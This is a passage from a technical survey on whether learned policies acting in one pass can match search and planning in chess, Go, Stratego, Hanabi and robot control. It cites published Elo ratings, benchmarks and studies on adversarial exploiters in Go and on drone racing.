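Members of the Leela Chess Zero project had made similar claims for their own networks before DeepMind's paper appeared. In February 2024 the project responded with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, which compared its networks directly with DeepMind's. On Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800, Leela's newest network solved more using its policy than DeepMind's did using a value lookup. Leela's testers estimated that a lookup usually gains about 150 Elo over a policy on such puzzles, so their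 network did better despite using the weaker method. However, they compared only puzzles, and puzzle accuracy is an unreliable guide to playing strength.

### Stronger networks since 2024

Playing results soon supported the Leela project's claim. Monroe and Chalmers reported a policy rated 2347 on the ChessBench tournament scale. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved on that with a network of 191 million parameters, trained on Leela's self-play games to predict how the search distributed its visits among moves.

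| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chessformer, policy alone | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, one-step lookup | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Largest ChessBench network, one-step lookup | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, policy alone | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, one-step lookup | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

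Chessformer's policy is a strict single pass, running the network once per move. It finished 75 points above the largest ChessBench network with about 1/56 of the computation. Each score has a margin of error of around 37 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The reduction in computation is clear, and most of it comes from using a single pass.

The design of the network matters too. During training, the ChessBench networks learn a code for each place in their input, and this code is the same for every arrangement of the pieces. Chessformer instead uses the current arrangement to compute how strongly each pair of squares should interact. In a test with small networks, this added 83 Elo points over a simpler position code.

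Chessformer's lookup beats its policy by 92 points, whereas the value players in the ChessBench experiment beat the imitator by 250 or more. A policy may learn better from a full distribution than from a single best move, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because AlphaZero's policy also learned from visit distributions and trailed its lookup by 215 points.

A better network also improves the search that uses it. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in the complete Leela engine with Chessformer, the engine gained more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with the new design later beat Stockfish in computer tournaments. Improving the network therefore also raises the level that one-pass play must reach to match search.

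*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports a more recent outside test of several one-pass and one-step players, each of which played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal 2000 Elo. The ChessBench networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2403, 2584 and 2505, compared with 2025, 2259 and 2299 in their developers' own tournament. The ratings are higher because the scale is different. The reversed order of the two largest networks has more to do with the opponent's weakness. They scored about 97% and 95% against it, and at scores that high, a difference of less than two percentage points becomes 79 Elo points.

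Extra computation before a move helps little if the program does not use it well. One example in Badanin's results is QUEEN, a language model that reasons in text before it moves. It took 35 seconds per move and was rated 2354, slightly below the smallest ChessBench network, which took 8 milliseconds.

### Training a policy for play without search

All of these networks learned from a program that searches, which may not be the best way to prepare a policy that will never search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move wins most often for a player that must choose each later move in a single pass. They also note that the training games contain positions reached by a searching player, which differ from those a weaker one-pass player will reach.

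They therefore took the Leela network that matches Chessformer and had it play itself with one pass per move. After each move, they measured how much the network's estimate of its winning chances had changed, which gives an estimate of the move's advantage. If the change was positive, training made the move more probable. A penalty kept the policy from dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without a penalty, the policy collapsed until a single opening sequence had 99.9% of the probability.

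After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. It scored 52% in games against the original. The measured gain is probably a little too high, since it is the largest among several versions. The result suggests that imitation had already captured most of what this network could do in one pass, although a longer training run or a larger network might improve on it.

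Training could also promote moves that the original policy had ranked close to the top, but it did not recover moves to which the policy had given very little probability. The original policy chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and training with the best-performing type of penalty corrected about 1,600 of them. None of these corrections came from the 390 positions where the original policy had given the right move a probability below 5%. In most of the original failures, the policy had already ranked the right move second. A search can recover a move with a very low probability if it eventually visits the move and finds a high value.

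Miłosz and colleagues also trained a control only on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, far more than with self-play, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Unlike most positions in a game, every puzzle contains a winning sequence, so a policy trained only on puzzles gets no practice in quiet positions where there is nothing to win immediately. Higher puzzle accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a one-pass player has come closer to a searcher.

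### Mates at increasing depth

Forced mates show more directly where a single pass fails, because the number of moves to mate is known exactly. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network on 20,000 positions at each depth from one to four and on 4,465 at depth five. At every turn, the policy had to choose a move that kept the forced mate.

| Mate in | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
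| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The decline is partly because longer mates require more correct moves. The last column removes this effect by estimating accuracy on the first move alone. After finding the first move of a mate in five, the player faces a mate in four. If that mate in four is about as hard as the ones in the test, first-move accuracy is roughly 58.0% divided by 77.2%. The policy would then find the first move of a mate in five only about three times in four, although it almost never misses a mate in one.

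Longer mates can also be harder for reasons other than depth, such as a first move that gives no check. A policy can also fail the test without losing the game, since a move that wins the queen instead of forcing mate counts as a failure but usually still wins. Even so, the pattern differs from that of a full search, which finds every mate in five once it covers nine moves, five by the attacker and four by the defender. The policy does much better than a program that could only see one move ahead, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's networks. But the scores alone don't show whether the policy looks ahead internally or relies on learned patterns.

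Self-play training raised the score on mates in four from 77% to about 81% and left the general pattern in place.

### Which kinds of match the evidence supports

If matching means choosing the same move as the searcher, the networks fall well short. A small ChessBench action-value network picked Stockfish's top move in 63% of test positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter imitator that did so in 56% of ordinary positions. Its move was among Stockfish's top three in 79% of them, so many disagreements were probably minor.

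Whether a network without search can play as well as one with search depends on which searcher it is compared with. Chessformer's one-step lookup has a rating of 2466, almost the same as the 2470 of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The ratings come from different tournaments, but they are roughly comparable because both use the largest ChessBench network, at 2299, as their reference point. Chessformer's single pass is about 100 points lower than either. Badanin tested weaker players directly against each other, and a one-pass player scored 57.5% against ChessLFM, a small language model using its own three-move search. Search had raised ChessLFM's rating by about 310 points, but not enough to make up for its weaker network. No test here shows a network playing as well in one pass as the same network does with a substantial search.

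A single pass that ties with search also falls behind when the search gets more time. Braun tested one small network with up to 100,000 simulations per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy alone) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

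Each row rests on only 100 games against one setting of Stockfish, and the first gain is unusually large because the policy was weak to begin with. Later gains are smaller but do not stop. Braun also compared a network with a copy 13 times smaller, which needed 850 simulations to equal the original's 64. Better networks can therefore replace a good deal of search, but a program with a larger search budget can still overtake them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) shows how strong complete engines can be, giving ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on an April 2026 list of chess programs, though that list uses its own scale.

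The networks cope least well with changes to the game. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, but the object of the game is the same. The smallest ChessBench network's rating against programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues found that their imitator still made legal moves in 96% of the unfamiliar starting positions, but it chose Stockfish's top move in only 23%. Its choice was in Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time, though random choice would achieve about 50%, since a player has only about 20 legal moves at the start.

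Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because it plays for checkmate, so they used a version that supports the variant's rules. In both variants, the imitator adapted its strategy somewhat but remained weaker than programs that search.

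## Other games: what search adds and what it costs to replace

In chess, a better network can make up for a smaller search, but comparisons between programs do not show how much extra training that takes. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, the connection game in which Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration.

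### An exchange rate for Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the network size and the amount of training. Programs can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could rate the models against perfect play. During training, every model searched 64 nodes (positions in the search tree) per move.

With that search fixed, ten times as much training compute raised the rating by about 500 Elo points, until the model approached perfect play. This rate was the same for every board size, but each step up in size required about seven times as much compute to reach perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rose predictably with network size in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

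Jones then varied the number of nodes at the moment of choice. At a given rating, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much test-time compute, meaning the computation done while playing:

test-time compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.2

This trade-off between training and search held down to a search of one node, where the program acts on the network's output alone. At that rate, replacing a 64-node search would take about 34 times as much training compute if the network stayed the same size. A larger network needs more compute per node, which offsets part of the compute saved by searching fewer nodes.

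Increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original amount but removes fourteen fifteenths of the compute used in play. This trade reduces total compute only if the program would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on playing. A program that plays millions of games could pass that point, but one built for a single match would use less compute overall by searching.

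The rate comes from tiny networks playing one game, on boards smaller than the 11×11 or larger ones used in competition. The extra training also consisted largely of more search, since training used a 64-node search regardless of how large the later search was. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes this fixed size in its reanalysis of some of Jones's data. At this rate, replacing the 1,600 simulations per move that AlphaGo Zero used in training would take about 530 times as much training, but that extrapolation goes far outside the range Jones tested.

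### Go from the policy alone

AlphaGo Zero gives the largest measured gap between a policy and the same network with search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both in a tournament of Go programs. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, earned a rating of 3,055, and the full system with five seconds per move earned 5,185. Taken literally, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full system. The two are too far apart to compare by direct play, so the gap depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network finished only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan used search and ran on 176 graphics chips in this tournament.

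More recent figures are for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learns by AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that without search, its best network at the time played at the level of a top-100 European player. They also call the same policy competitive with top professionals, which is a stronger claim because the best professionals are East Asian and well ahead of most of Europe's top hundred.

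KataGo's policy-only play also involves slightly more than a single network pass. The program averages the network's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board. One of the network's inputs marks stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, a forced chase that can cross the whole board. To fill in that input, KataGo has to play out the chase in ordinary code.

KataGo needs only a little search to surpass the best humans. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 visits per move for a network from December 2023, where a visit is roughly one simulation. A Go transformer trained for the same paper needed 32,768 visits to reach top human level, 512 times as many. KataGo had at least 28 times as much training, but at the Hex rate that would account for only about a 50-fold difference in search. The comparison is rough because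 the two networks also differ in design, but it gives little reason to expect the Hex rate to hold in Go.

### Games with hidden information

Search is harder to use when players know things that their opponents do not. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and hides their identities from the opponent. Suppose weak and strong pieces are equally common, and strong pieces always advance while weak ones advance with probability b. An unidentified piece that advances is then weak with probability b/(1 + b). If attacking it gains 2 points when it is weak and loses 1 when it is strong, attacking gains points on average only if b is above 0.5. The right move therefore depends on how often the opponent bluffs by advancing weak pieces, which is not visible on the board. The best rate of bluffing depends in turn on how often the other player attacks, so good players have to randomise.

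Successful poker programs search by reasoning about all the hands the players could hold. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. A Stratego player, by contrast, can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a program that does not use search. Its network takes the visible board and the last 40 moves as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training pushes the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings, which Perolat and colleagues describe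 as human expert level.

Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, dispute how much those games show. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

Ataraxos adds search to a policy trained by self-play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays each candidate move forward using its own policy for both sides, and averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts probability towards the moves that scored well, with a penalty for moving far from the original policy.

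| Ataraxos in Stratego | Seconds per move | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, without the second network's guesses | 1.07 | 2148 |
| The same as the third row, without the penalty for leaving the policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search gains 123 points over the policy alone, which should therefore score about 33% against it. More than half of that gain disappears if the program assumes that the opponent has been moving at random, although the margins of error are around 40 points. Without the penalty, the program plays much worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of its own policy that real opponents do not share.

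With search, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Its advantage over DeepNash cannot all come from search, because it also learned more efficiently, from about 160 million games compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. The two programs have not played each other because DeepMind reported that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, allows a more direct comparison with people. Without search, the policy won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. It scored 55% against Niemeijer, who ranked first, counting draws as half, and the version with search later scored 67% against him. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in 50 games. Niemeijer had also played a whole match against the policy before he faced the version with search,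 and what he learned from it may have hidden part of the benefit of search.

Search helped more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Sokota and colleagues counted in how many of 10,000 games a team earned the maximum score.

| Players | Perfect games, policy alone | Perfect games, all players searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
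| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

In the five-player game, a single searching player raised the rate to 39.2%, and each additional one raised it further. The average score rose only from 23.5 to 24.4 out of 25, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure.

As in chess, extra search time brings diminishing returns. Zhang and Sandholm, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), tested their program Obscuro in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. When they doubled its time per move from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second, it scored 56.4% against the version with less time. Doubling from 8 to 16 seconds gave a score of 52.3%. The eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds add up to roughly 240 Elo points.

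The gain from search can also be small when a program searches only occasionally. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game with random draws. The agent searches only in certain major fights, and only when the policy's most probable action has a probability below 0.9. Search raised its win rate by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

### Real-time games and memory

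Learned policies without search have had some of their best results against people in real-time games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the grandmaster league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, the same year. DeepMind also trained agents that beat strong human players at Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter. Perolat and colleagues note that most decisions in these games have to be fast and instinctive. Human opponents therefore also have little time to look ahead, which favours a policy that acts in one pass.

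All three systems used recurrent networks, so each decision took one pass but also drew on memory from earlier passes. Memory matters in these games because what a player sees now may not show where an enemy unit went a minute ago. It also means that each choice depends on computation from earlier passes, although this computation summarises the past and is not lookahead. DeepNash has no such memory, but it gets part of the same information from the 40 moves in its input.

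A recent example is Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid with hidden territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer policy for seven days on four GPUs, using only wins and losses as the reward. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These results don't measure how much search would have added, but they show that a policy can reach the level of top human players without it.

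### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

A program with a high average score can still have a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter to beat one particular KataGo network, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The exploiter gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. Otherwise, the exploiter plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
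| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Search therefore helps, but only when given an impractical amount of time, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring of stones. Its search uses value estimates from the same network, so it probably repeats the network's mistake in every line that stops before the capture.

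A little search greatly reduces some other weaknesses. An earlier exploiter got KataGo to end the game too soon and won 99.9% of games against the policy alone. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits per move. It rose back to 88% when the exploiter simulated KataGo's search exactly, though this took the exploiter much more compute.

KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, and Tseng and colleagues trained new exploiters against the updated networks. One beat a May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for this research. Even after Tseng and colleagues repeatedly retrained a KataGo network against successive exploiters, a new exploiter won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only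 4% at 4,096. Their transformer lost to an exploiter trained against it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks.

### Where search adds most

Playing without search against the same network with search, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to score almost nothing in Go, Leela about 4% in chess and Ataraxos 33% in Stratego. These scores allow only a rough comparison between games because the searches differ. Ataraxos adjusts its policy only once per move, which Sokota and colleagues acknowledge limits how much it can gain, whereas a tree search in Go or chess can keep improving its choice as the tree grows.

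The large gains from search in Go and chess most plausibly come from long forced sequences in which one wrong move changes the result. A ladder in Go is simple to follow move by move, but a network has to predict in one pass whether a distant stone will interrupt it. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, although human beginners learn them early. In Stratego, the result of a long sequence usually depends on pieces whose identities the program can only guess, so looking further ahead gives an average over many possibilities instead of a definite answer.

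Search also depends on predicting the other players correctly. In the Hanabi tests, every player was a copy of the same program, so the simulated partners behaved much like the real ones. This would help explain why search produced large gains in Hanabi despite the hidden information. The five-player policy also had the most room to improve, since it rarely achieved a perfect score without search. A Stratego opponent may play quite differently from the simulated one, which is why Ataraxos has to stay close to its original policy.

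The training method could also matter. Ataraxos trained its policy by having it play without search, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy was trained to imitate a search and never to win games without one. In chess, though, retraining Leela's policy for play without search gained only about 17 Elo points, so the difference in training probably explains little of the gap in Go.

*Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviews 129 articles that applied tree search guided by neural networks to practical problems outside games. Guided search tended to find better solutions than learning methods that use no model, in the articles that compared them. Kemmerling and colleagues caution that this may only reflect a tendency to publish positive results.

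## Robot control and learned world models: policy against online planning

A Go program can search with the exact rules of the game, spend seconds on a move and choose from a finite list. A robot usually has only an approximate model of the world, may have to act a hundred times a second, and chooses continuous quantities such as motor torques. Planning before each action can therefore fail in ways that it does not in board games, and a trained policy often does as well or better.

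### Planning by sampling

Model-predictive control makes a new short plan before every action. With continuous actions the planner cannot try every option, so it often samples instead. The simplest method, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes under the name random shooting, draws action sequences at random, predicts the result of each with the model and picks the best. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) refines its sample in rounds:

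1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Use the model to predict where each sequence leads, and score the result.
3. Keep roughly the best tenth, and shift the distribution's mean and spread towards them.
4. Repeat for several rounds, carry out the first action of the plan, and start again from the next state.

With 300 sequences and 30 rounds, one decision takes 9,000 predictions, and the result can still be poor. *Exploring Model-based Planning with Policy Networks* (Wang and Ba, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Sequences for either side score well, but averaging them sends the arm into the obstacle.

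Long plans are also hard to find by sampling. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) consider a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads onward and the other nine rule out any reward. A planner that samples 1,000 random three-step sequences finds a good one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10³)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. For ten-step sequences the probability is about one in ten million, even if the model and the value function are perfect. A one-step lookup with the same value function would choose correctly every time.

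Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead and rely on learned values for the rest. TD-MPC2, a leading system of this kind, plans three steps ahead and scores each sequence as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃))

The model predicts the rewards and states, and Q is a learned action value. The policy π also proposes some of the sequences. Since the system contains both a planner and a policy, researchers can switch off the planner to see what it contributed.

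### Which uses of planning MuZero needs

The most systematic test of this kind used MuZero, which searches with a learned model. MuZero uses search during training to produce the targets that the policy learns to imitate and to choose the actions that generate training data, and after training to choose actions in the test. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) removed these uses in different combinations on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The paper scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

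| What the full search is used for | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (one-step lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

A policy that trained with search and then acted without it kept a median of about 90% of the performance across tasks. Search during the test was crucial in Acrobot and Go but added little in most of the other tasks.

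The search used in training also did not usually have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps, the policy still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in those two games and in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt it in Minipacman. Using PUCT beyond the first move, instead of sampling from the policy, mattered only in Go.

Extra search after training did not reliably help either. In the seven tasks other than Go, raising the budget from the usual 10–50 simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 percentage points below the normal system's. Errors in the learned model could explain some of the drop, since each prediction starts from the previous one. The model was not the only weak part, though, because replacing it with the real simulator raised the median to only about 2 points above normal.

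The value function was also weak. When Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which examines every action whether or not the policy favours it, performance fell sharply. Sokoban has five actions, so five expansions amount to a one-step value lookup. This lookup did much worse than the policy alone, although in chess a one-step lookup does better than the policy. They suggest that value estimates are less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, so a search that ignores the policy runs into large errors. Agents were trained separately on each of the eight tasks, and most tasks were deterministic and fully visible, so the 90% figure may not carry over to messier problems.

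### Distilling a planner into a policy

Wang and Ba built POPLIN, a system in which a policy proposes actions, a planner called CEM improves them, and the policy then trains on the improved actions. Without the planner, the policy performed well on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, but almost randomly on the walking robots Ant and Walker2D. The loss was large on Ant, where the best planner scored 2,330 and random actions scored 478. The policy generally performed worse than the planner, and its performance depended on how it was trained. One version, which used the policy only as a starting point for the planner's search, performed well with planning but poorly without it.

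Distillation can work on harder problems if the policy is trained the right way. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot and a 20-joint humanoid in simulation to reach thousands of different target poses. A planner chose half of the actions during training. A policy that learned from this data by ordinary reinforcement learning performed no better on its own than one trained without a planner. When they also trained it to copy the recorded actions, it could act without the planner with no loss of performance. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) likewise trains a policy on the planner's actions, giving more weight to those that earned high returns. Removing this step lowered the average score on both humanoid tasks tested, though results varied widely between runs.

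Planners also depend on policies to suggest sensible actions. Byravan and colleagues gave one planner the exact simulator, 2,000 random sequences per decision and a horizon of 30 steps. The humanoid scored 13 at walking forward, where a well-trained agent scores about 480. A policy that had learned typical movements from a successful agent, but had no information about the task, scored 277 without planning. Adding a planner to this policy gave scores from 112 to 338, depending on the planner and the model, so planning sometimes made a usable policy worse.

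### When a planner makes a policy worse

To find the cause of such failures, Chang and colleagues removed the planner from TD-MPC2 and added the same planner to MR.Q, a system that has similar networks and learns a model but normally acts from its policy alone. TD-MPC2 did better with its planner on 11 of 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, but worse with it on four of five tasks from another set, Gym. MR.Q did worse with the planner on 16 of the 17 tasks. The planner also affects which data the system learns from, so these results combine its effect on training with its effect on the final choice of action.

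The two systems' models were about equally accurate, so model error does not explain why the planner helped one and harmed the other. Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to inflated value estimates. Training moves the estimated value of each recorded action towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). If a planner chose the recorded actions, the system may never have tried the policy's action π(s′) in s′, so no experience corrects an estimate that is too high. The planner then tends to choose sequences that end in states whose values are overestimated. Even random errors cause some of this, because the highest-scoring of 100 equally good sequences is the one with the largest upward error.

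Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest estimate. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, and the scales differ between columns.

| System | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid tasks, no hands | Humanoid tasks, with hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR.Q, policy alone | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q, with planner | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

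Even with this remedy, planning clearly beats the policy only on the humanoid tasks. On Gym the difference is within the margin of error, and on the Control Suite the policy alone is slightly ahead. MRS.Q also changes a few other training settings, so planning may not explain all of the humanoid gains. The pattern fits an earlier result in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), where the planner's lead over the policy tended to be larger for robots with many joints.

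A short plan guarantees little protection from errors in the estimated values. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) proves that planning H steps ahead reduces the effect of these errors to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times their effect on a policy that maximises the estimated value, where γ is the discount factor. With three steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is about 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%, although the real one may be larger.

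### Drone racing

In drone racing, a policy that acts in one pass has beaten planners. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a small network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with two forms of model-predictive control. *Trajectory tracking* first computes the fastest flight, which takes hours, and then plans online to stay on it. *Contouring control* plans online to move quickly along a reference path and can adjust its timing.

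All three used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. Each cell gives the average lap time and success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
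| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planners were slightly faster when their model was nearly right but crashed when the model was wrong. Engineers can make the planners safer by slowing them down. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every real flight with a lap time of 6.12 seconds.

Song and colleagues tested whether the policy won because reinforcement learning is better at optimising or because the policy had a better objective. They first trained a network on the planner's own objective, staying close to the precomputed trajectory. It followed the trajectory less accurately than the planner did, and it also failed in the realistic simulator. They then trained a network on the successful policy's objective, which rewards progress towards the next gate and penalises crashes. This network passed every gate in the realistic simulator. They conclude that the policy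 won because it had a better objective. A planner that must follow a trajectory keeps trying to follow it even after a disturbance has made it impossible to fly, whereas the policy only has to get through the gates. Randomly varying the drone's physics during training made the policy more robust still.

The planners in the study needed a simplified objective because they could not optimise progress through the gates directly, so the result does not show that acting in one pass beats planning when both optimise the same objective. A sampling planner such as CEM could in principle optimise gate progress, because it needs only a score for each action sequence, but Song and colleagues did not test one.

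The policy also beat three professional pilots, including a world champion, though it had the advantage of a motion-capture system and a shorter reaction delay. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reports that another learned system, Swift, beat champion pilots using only the drone's own sensors, and that learned policies now outperform model-predictive control in racing and drifting.

### How much search is useful

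Three studies from late 2026 measure how much a program gains from more search. In all three, the gain either soon levels off or depends on another factor.

Tao and Wang (2026), in *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces*, simulate a vehicle that drives around recharging 250 wireless sensors before their batteries run out. From about 1,125 possible stops at first, a policy proposes up to 32, and a tree search compares what would follow from each. Taking the policy's top choice without searching reduced the share of sensors that survived by 1.4 percentage points, or about 3.5 sensors, and increased the distance driven by 23%. Replacing the policy's proposals with random ones reduced survival by 8.8 points, so good proposals mattered much more than the search.

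With 32 simulated steps per decision, the search tried each proposed stop about once and gained nothing measurable. With 128 steps, it gained 1.3 points and spent most of its steps simulating what would happen after the first stop. Increasing the number of steps to as many as 2,048 brought no measurable further gain. These comparisons used ten scenarios. In a separate test on 30 new scenarios, the full system kept 45.5% of sensors alive and a hand-designed scheduler kept 44.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

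In PushT, a robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Zeer, Shbib and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead*, took a trained policy that failed in all 50 attempts and added a search over small variations of its actions. Success rose to 18%. Searching to a depth of two, four or eight made no difference. Doubling the number of branches kept at each level from four to eight nearly doubled the running time, and successes fell from nine to five (10%). That drop could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that larger trees help. The search also used the exact simulator and the true measure of progress, neither of which a real robot would have.

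A planner's target can matter more than how much it searches. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, used a fixed world model to reach goals given as images. The usual planner picks the actions whose predicted result looks most like the goal. Their alternative finds a recorded trajectory that leads from a similar situation towards a similar goal, and aims for the point five actions along it. Across four simulated tasks, with 128 attempts at each, average success rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of CEM search with the nearby target beat 30 rounds with the final goal.

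They also prove that aiming directly at a distant goal can fail even with perfect predictions. For example, suppose a vehicle is at (−1, 1) on a road shaped like y = x², its goal is at (2, 4), and each action moves it up to 0.125 to the right. Its squared distance from the goal is 18. After five full actions, the squared distance has grown to about 20.5, because the road first dips away from the goal. A planner that looks five actions ahead therefore never moves, however thoroughly it searches. It would have to look 11 actions ahead to find a position closer to the goal than its starting point.

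Learning a better measure of distance is another way around this problem. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that the distance between two internal states reflects how many steps separate them. In a task with a wall and a door, the best version raised success from 55% to 71% when the robot took small steps. The gain in a maze task, from 54% to 63%, is within sampling error for 80 attempts.

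### When planning is worth its cost

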